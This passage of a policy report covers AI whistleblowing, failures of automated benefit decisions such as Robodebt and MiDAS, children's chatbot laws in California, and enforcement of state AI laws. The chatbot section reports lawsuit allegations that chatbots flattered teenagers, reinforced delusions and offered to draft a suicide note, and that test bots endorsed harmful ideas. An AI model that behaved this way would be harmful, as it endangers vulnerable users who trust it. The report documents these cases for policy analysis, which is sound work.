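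None of the main AI laws or bills offers whistleblowers rewards, which are the subject of the most encouraging studies. Copying the reward system would not help much at present. If California paid the top rate of 30% on SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the whistleblower would get $300,000, or about six and a half months of Ana's pay. Rewards would be worth considering only alongside much higher penalties. Even then, someone who warned about a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

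All of this research is about fraud, which leaves financial records and measurable losses. There is no comparable study of AI companies. Ganz and Koch recommend that California's yearly summaries of employee reports also cover how long the state took to respond and how retaliation claims ended. Researchers could then start to measure whether the protections work.

### Leaks, trade secrets and mistaken reports

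AI companies have reason to worry that departing staff will take trade secrets to competitors. xAI, for example, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that it said a former engineer had stolen. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the alleged theft, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Whistleblower laws do not protect someone who takes secrets to a competitor, so a company can keep strict confidentiality agreements to prevent this and still allow staff to report to officials.

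Reports to California officials are also fairly secure. The state exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing them to other parts of government. Employees' own protection from trade secret claims is less certain. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if their purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher who used secret test results to warn about a danger that breaks no law might face a claim. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for every protected disclosure, which would solve this problem.

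Going public is harder to justify. An employee who published a method for defeating a model's safeguards could cause the harm they feared. Gitau and colleagues would still protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch advised against this in the same month, arguing that it has no precedent in the United States. That is not quite true, since federal employees can often take unclassified information to the press, although private-sector workers rarely have such a right.

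The EU directive offers a workable compromise because it generally protects people who go public after an authority misses its deadline to act, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. To copy the first condition, a state would have to set a deadline for its own officials. It could also exclude from protection any details that would help someone carry out an attack.

Some reports will be wrong. Ana, for example, might not know that the evaluators repeated their tests on the final model a week later. Investigating her report would take some staff time, and a report to the attorney general could bring an unwelcome inquiry. An internal channel that employees trust reduces this burden, since the company could send her the second set of results in its next monthly update.

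## Protecting people judged by automated systems

Most of the duties described so far produce documents for officials, auditors and watchdog groups. They do little for someone who has lost a benefit, a job or a medical treatment because of a computer's output. That person often doesn't know that a system was involved, so has no reason to look for anything its operator has published. Contesting the decision takes time, old records and often a lawyer, whom people who depend on a benefit can rarely afford.

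The governments of Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have harmed tens of thousands of people or more in this way. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fairly simple rules and the Dutch one calculated a statistical risk score, so none of them was anything like a frontier model.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The department had only the totals that employers reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, so its system spread them evenly:

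assumed fortnightly income = reported income ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. The system would divide A$13,000 by 26 and count A$500 as her income for every fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$2,860, although she owed nothing.

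Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and asked employers for details. The new system left recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also deliberately left the responsible division's telephone number off the letters. If someone had moved and never saw the letter, the system averaged their income anyway. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

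Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with the head of the department in 2017, without success. Tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The government stopped raising debts this way in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that there was no legal basis for it.

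The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. The anti-corruption commission cleared four other people and referred no one for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 claimants will share it.

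Under Robodebt, no one checked the evidence before the department demanded money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules. It also recommended a body to audit the systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all the Commission's recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider these two. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed on either, and that reviewers of some newer automated assessments can only order the system to decide again. The government has, however, changed its budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

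### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to contain errors. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials were not told why a claim had scored high.

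If parents received €15,000 in a year and could not show that they had paid €500 of their own share, the authority could demand the full €15,000 back. It often refused payment plans to parents it had labelled as fraudulent, and many fell deep into debt. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on it. The National Ombudsman criticised the same cases that year. The highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

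In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was discriminatory and later fined it €2.75 million.

The risk model was only one cause of this. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the repayment rule would have ruined families no matter how officials selected them. The parents most needed an explanation they could respond to and a penalty in proportion to the mistake. The Netherlands has since dropped the model, softened the repayment rule, offered victims at least €30,000 each, and opened a public register of government algorithms.

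### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers had reported and treated many discrepancies as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could average a worker's earnings, in this case over the weeks of a quarter, and so find "undeclared" income in weeks when the person had earned nothing.

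MiDAS then posted a short questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. Those found guilty had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a disputed $1,000 became a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

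Lawyers for claimants complained to the federal Labor Department in 2015, and the United Auto Workers union sued. That summer, Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases without staff. The agency later reviewed 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone and concluded that 85% of the fraud findings were wrong.

Michigan repaid about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court let victims seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process, and the state then settled for $20 million. A law passed in late 2016 forbids the agency to find fraud based solely on a discrepancy a computer identified. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently whether the claimant acted intentionally.

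### Protections that follow from the failures

Stronger protections would have limited the damage in each of these cases. People need notice that reaches them, not a message left unread in an online account. They also need reasons specific enough to respond to. The Australian notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so even people with payslips could not tell which figure to dispute.

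Agencies should test a system before using it. Officials in Australia and Michigan could have run their systems on a few hundred old cases and compared the results with payslips, which would have exposed the averaging error at little cost. Australia did run pilots in 2015, and only about 40% of people contacted the department, but it launched the full system without evaluating the pilots properly.

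Before a penalty takes effect, a person with the power to overrule the system should look at the evidence. An appeal should also suspend collection, because otherwise someone who is right may lose wages for months while waiting to prove it. The Royal Commission recommended such a pause unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. The ignored tribunal rulings also suggest that when an appeal shows a method is unlawful, the agency should have to stop using it in every similar case or take the question to a higher court.

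A public register would let lawyers and researchers connect complaints that look like isolated errors. Publishing the exact indicators a fraud model uses could help people evade it, so an agency might give those only to an auditor. That reason for secrecy does not apply to how a benefit is calculated, which claimants are entitled to know.

### European rules and their postponement

The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people has applied since February 2025. It would not have stopped any of these systems, because it covers only AI that distorts people's behaviour, and a wrong fraud score harms people without doing that.

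The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants or to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. Developers must test these systems and design them so that people can oversee and override them. Organisations that use them must tell the people affected. Public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders and health insurers, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them.

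These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect six days earlier. The regulation delays the duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the deadlines were moved so that technical standards can be ready first.

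The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. This right entitles a person to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and the main elements of that decision. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed. People therefore probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

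The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it generally lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve the score.

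### Minimum practices for US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for AI in federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that this includes systems that decide eligibility for benefits, detect fraud, diagnose patients or screen applicants for federal jobs. For these, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

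1. test the system before deployment
2. assess its likely effects, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
3. monitor its performance and any harm
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback

None of these practices requires an agency to suspend a penalty during an appeal or to tell people that AI helped decide their case. The Biden-era memorandum that the current one replaced did require such notice. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would unacceptably impede critical operations, and limited pilots are exempt. The current memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

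A larger gap is that the memorandum excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It would therefore not cover Robodebt or much of MiDAS. The AI Act has a similar exclusion. A drafter should define coverage by the decision being made, since a wrong debt does the same harm whether a neural network or simple division produced it.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined their 2025 inventories, written before that deadline, and found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems, including some not yet in use. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of them and left the question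 blank for 317. An appeal process may exist where the answer is blank, but people could not learn about it from the inventory.

Some agencies caught up by the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. Together they account for 169 of the 445 systems, many of them for law enforcement.

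An agency can also avoid the practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Brookings matched entries across two years and found that agencies had downgraded 32 uses, most often claiming that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Employers can avoid New York City's hiring audits with much the same argument. Some downgrades are probably right, such as the Energy Department's two, which were for general office assistants.

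The Small Business Administration has a weaker case, because the memorandum presumes fraud detection to be high-impact. The agency was testing a model to flag possibly fraudulent pandemic loans and had left it out of its inventory. Its inspector general considered this a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency has since agreed to develop a better process for identifying such uses. An independent inspector brought the dispute to light, which is a reason to give someone outside the agency the final say on classification.

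### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and to assess each system's impact every year. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies objected to the cost and that many in the industry warned firms would avoid doing business in the state.

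Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. This standard is broader than OMB's "principal basis" standard, and the law's definition of the technology seems broad enough to include simple rules.

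The law that replaced Colorado's 2024 AI law focuses on notice, recordkeeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). People can also get a plain-language explanation and correct wrong data (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

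The new law drops the yearly assessments and, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out, the duty to prevent discrimination. Individual rights are a poor substitute for these because a rejected applicant can learn why a tool scored her badly, but not that it rejects women twice as often as men. Someone has to compare results across groups to find that out.

| Protection | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
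|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system was used | From December 2027 | No | From January 2027 |
| Testing before use | From December 2027 | Yes | No |
| A person who can overrule it | From December 2027 | Yes | On review |
| Reasons for the decision | Probably from December 2027 | No | From January 2027 |
| Appeal that suspends the penalty | No | Appeal only | Human review only |
| Public register | Probably from December 2027, in part | Yearly inventory | No |

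### Whether human reviewers correct the system

All three sets of rules rely on human judgment, but reviewers often defer to the automated system. In Michigan, employees took some part in another 22,589 fraud cases, and 44% of those findings were also wrong, which means almost 10,000 false accusations. That error rate was much lower than when the computer acted alone, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

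Medical studies have measured the effect more directly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

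People do not always defer to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. They suggest that the childcare scandal may have made Dutch officials more alert. The experiments do not show whether people trust both kinds of advice too much.

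The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He proposes requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. One way to test this is to have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. If these staff find that 20% of the system's fraud flags are wrong, but the regular reviewers overturn only 1%, the reviewers are approving flags they should reject. Reviewers also need the underlying evidence, enough time, and no quota that penalizes them for disagreeing with the system.

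### Cost and delay

Human checks are expensive at scale. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australian staff would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies that Robodebt first targeted. But many of those files were not worth reviewing. Staff had already been choosing the cases most likely to involve large overpayments, and the Royal Commission thought they had probably recovered most of the money. Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation cost Australia far more than it had gained from Robodebt, and the Dutch government is spending billions of euros on similar redress.

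Delay can also hurt the people these rules protect, since someone waiting for a first benefit payment would rather have a fast automated approval than a careful human one in six weeks. A statute can avoid most of this delay by letting systems approve claims automatically and requiring a person to check only refusals, reductions and accusations of fraud. Suspending collection during an appeal costs the state some interest and a few unrecovered debts. The state could discourage hopeless appeals by charging interest on debts that the appeal confirms, as long as the rate is low enough that people with a good case still appeal.

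## Protecting children who use chatbots

A right of appeal does not help a child who confides in a chatbot for hours a day, because no one has made a decision about the child that could be appealed. Parents may not see the conversations until something has gone wrong. Some of these chatbots are companions, which act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, but teenagers also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT.

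### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations on Character.AI, a service where people create fictional characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. The defendants settled her case and four others in January 2026 (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

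Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents say in their lawsuit that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to them and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI responded in court that it was not responsible, that Adam had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, a chatbot can repeatedly urge a user to seek help and still harm them in its other replies.

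On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, accusing it of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that many other AI products lack its protections for teenagers. Florida had sued in June. Oregon sued in November and is seeking at least $2.035 billion (Megaw, *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, 2026). OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed in October over the death of a 15-year-old.

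Even when chat logs establish what a chatbot wrote, it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot, because suicide usually has several causes and a teenager already in distress may spend more time with a chatbot. A legislature can ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm without settling that question, since such encouragement has no benefit to weigh against the risk, but it needs better evidence to limit ordinary use.

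### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in 2025. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put its platform up for sale (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The attorneys general say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The draft sale contract omitted all nine conditions that a coalition of states had set for protecting the data (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

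A new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI says that the buyer will keep the service running and will receive user data for that purpose, but that no under-18 accounts or their data will transfer. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

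This promise depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The company could still transfer the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The sale also includes the company's AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first find out how the company built them, because it may have had no right to collect some of the training data. That seems reasonable, since removing a child's account does not remove what a model has learned from it.

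### How many children use chatbots, and how the chatbots respond

In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers later that year and found that 64% used chatbots, but only 9% used Character.AI, a companion service. Some teenagers in the first survey were probably counting general assistants as companions. A law that covered only specialised companion services would miss most of the chatbots teenagers use.

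In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, but their responses to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots. He asked each bot to endorse six bad ideas, such as avoiding all human contact for a month, and the bots did so in 19 of 60 cases. Both studies predate current models, and neither measured what happens over months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

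### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Its additional protections for children apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives operators some reason not to find out users' ages.

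Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. The Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children*. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must do the following from July 1, 2027:

- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and reduce them
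- publish a child safety policy
- turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of past conversations
- limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romance, claiming to be conscious, flattering excessively or discouraging breaks
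- let outsiders report incidents to the company

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a child | Users the operator knows are minors | Users an age check identifies, or everyone |
| Reminders that it is a machine | Every three hours | Periodically in long conversations |
| Sexual content | No explicit images or urging minors into explicit conduct | Also no obscene material or simulated romance |
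| Audits | None | Every two years, starting by 2029 |
| Civil penalties | None of its own | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
| Damages in private suits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |

If an operator negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children and a court counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

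The right to sue is narrower. A child must have suffered actual harm from a breach of the rules on crisis response, usage safeguards, default settings, notices or harmful output. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The right doesn't cover faulty age checks or the sale of a child's chats. Bill digests published by CalMatters show that earlier drafts also allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk. Legislators removed both provisions.

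Under California's statute, if a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This choice could protect a teenager whose parents are part of the danger. It also makes the statute more flexible than the rule Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which is that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years. It does not have to tell any public official, but a minimum standard should require it to, because otherwise the state may learn of a death only when the family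 complains.

SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors on January 1, 2027, six months before most of its own protections start. During those months, neither law will require reminders every three hours or limits on sexual content for minors. The legislature could have avoided this gap by delaying the repeal until July.

Another weakness of the ban on selling children's data is that SB 1119 doesn't define a sale. Under California's general privacy law, transferring data as part of a bankruptcy is not a sale, and a future buyer of a failed chatbot company could argue that the same exception applies. A drafter should address bankruptcy explicitly.

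Companies with less than $500 million in revenue need no audit until 2032. According to a California Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network, a business group, objected that a similar bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The exemption addresses that objection, but Character.AI would almost certainly have qualified for it despite having millions of young users. A threshold based on the number of child users would fit the risk better.

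### Rules elsewhere

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol and to notify users, at the start of each conversation and every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. These rules apply to users of all ages, so they don't need an age check. Since March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual and self-harm content.

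The most prominent federal proposal, the GUARD Act, is stricter. As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, it would ban AI companions for minors, require proof of age such as a government ID, and impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage minors to attempt suicide or engage in sexual conduct.

### Age checks and privacy

Rules for children work only if the company can tell which users are children and acts on that information. According to PPC Land, investigators' test accounts that gave an age of 13 still reached explicit conversations on Character.AI.

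SB 1119 relies on another California law, which starts in January 2027, to determine users' ages. Under that law, whoever sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the operating system or app store tells each app only which of four age brackets the user falls into, so the chatbot company never sees an ID. If the company can't get this signal, it must determine age by the method in California's social media law. It can also skip the check and apply the main child protections to everyone, which would put a daily limit on adults too.

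The device signal collects little data but is easy to cheat, because a child who sets up a phone alone can enter a false birth date. An ID check is harder to fool but creates records that thieves can steal. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. The device signal seems the better minimum for ordinary chatbots. Services that offer sexual content could justify a stricter check if an outside firm performs it, passes on only the result and deletes the document.

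### Free-speech limits

American companies may challenge some of these rules under the First Amendment, which protects both minors' and adults' access to lawful speech. Early in Garcia's case, in 2025, the judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech, but the settlement prevented an appeal on the question. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites that year, though its reasoning concerned material that states may already keep from children.

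SB 1119's limits on notifications and session length are probably easier to defend in court than its ban on excessive praise, because the ban depends on what the chatbot writes and excessive praise is hard to define. In 2025, a federal appeals court largely refused to block California's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for minors, but it blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts. Parents can change SB 1119's time limits, which should also make those limits easier to defend. The bill has a severability clause, so a court could strike down one rule and leave the others.

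### Evidence for the protections

There is little evidence that reminding children a chatbot is a machine protects them. The New York Times reported that Sewell Setzer knew his companion was not a real person, and the service displayed a warning that its characters' words were made up. Reminders may help younger children, but they do not address attachment in someone who already understands that the chatbot is a machine.

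Suicide protocols have better support, though most of it is indirect. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for its predecessor. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers to crisis lines were less intent on dying by the end of the call, but the study had no comparison group. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot's referral prevents self-harm. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report yearly to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to a California Assembly analysis. The reports will include the number of referrals but not what happened to the children afterwards.

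The case for time limits rests mainly on plausible reasoning rather than direct evidence. Shorter sessions should help if safeguards weaken in long conversations. In a 2025 trial of 981 adults, people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavier use. David Zendle and colleagues found no credible evidence that China's 2019 limits on minors' video game time reduced heavy gaming, though their data could not separate children from adults. California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to a competitor's chatbot.

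Optional parental controls reach few children. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022. SB 1119 instead makes the protective settings the default and keeps them on if no parent has linked an account.

A total ban like the one in the GUARD Act may deprive some teenagers of something useful. McBain and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those said it had helped. In a study of 1,006 adult students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are users' own impressions, but they count against a total ban.

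In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 1119 partly because it preserves teenagers' access to chatbots. It also argued that memory helps a chatbot detect worrying patterns, and the statute exempts information needed for a child's safety from its default ban on memory. But an operator that excludes children avoids nearly all of the law's duties, and a small company may find excluding them cheaper than complying. A legislature could reduce the incentive to exclude children by providing free risk-assessment templates and shared safety tests, while keeping the crisis protocol and the ban on encouraging self-harm mandatory for every operator.

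## Enforcing the rules: regulators, penalties and lawsuits

Penalties under California's law on children's chatbots increase with the number of children a company has wronged. The state frontier AI laws cap penalties at $1 million or $3 million per violation, regardless of company size.

A fine is also the last step in enforcement. A public body must first receive information about a possible violation, have the power to demand more, and employ people who can understand it. Someone must have the right to sue. Each of the three state laws is weak on at least one of these points.

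### Regulators and their powers

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), allows the office to share incident reports with other state agencies but does not require it to, so the attorney general may never see a report that would justify a suit. The law also gives the office no power to question a developer, inspect its records or fine it.

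New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services is closer to a conventional regulator. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office write rules and consider requiring companies to provide copies of their frameworks or more information after an incident. The additional information could make up for the very short incident form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

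The New York office must leave most violations to the attorney general. It can impose a penalty itself only if a large developer fails to file an accurate disclosure statement or pay its share of the office's costs. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day, while a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day.

Illinois avoids California's problem because its attorney general also receives the incident reports. Large developers there must renew their disclosure statements every year, rather than every two years as in New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the attorney general as the law's only enforcer, but the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, lets the emergency agency impose the same $1,000 daily penalty as New York's office.

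Both states forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. Neither law lets the regulator reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous, as a licensing law might. The statement may be more useful for getting information from developers, because the regulator decides what it must contain and could probably ask how much compute each model used.

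The European AI Office has the broadest powers. It can demand documents, test a company's model, and require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading answers.

| Regime | Who receives incident reports | Regulator's power to demand more | Who can penalise a company |
|---|---|---|---|
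| California | Office of Emergency Services | None in SB 53 | Attorney general, through a court |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | By rule or through the disclosure statement | Attorney general, through a court; the office for disclosure failures |
| Illinois | Emergency agency and attorney general | Through the disclosure statement | Attorney general, through a court; the agency for disclosure failures |
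| EU | AI Office | Yes, backed by fines | European Commission |

New York and Illinois charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering their laws, while SB 53 contains no such fee. New York's financial regulator already gets all its funding from the more than 3,000 institutions it supervises, according to the New York State Assembly. AI developers can't gain leverage by withholding their fee, because one that refuses to pay is barred from operating a frontier model in the state.

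A well-funded regulator may still lack expertise, because AI companies want to hire the same people. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote has since joined California's emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

### What a fine costs a company

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the maximum penalty for one violation under each regime, with the EU's percentage converted into dollars.

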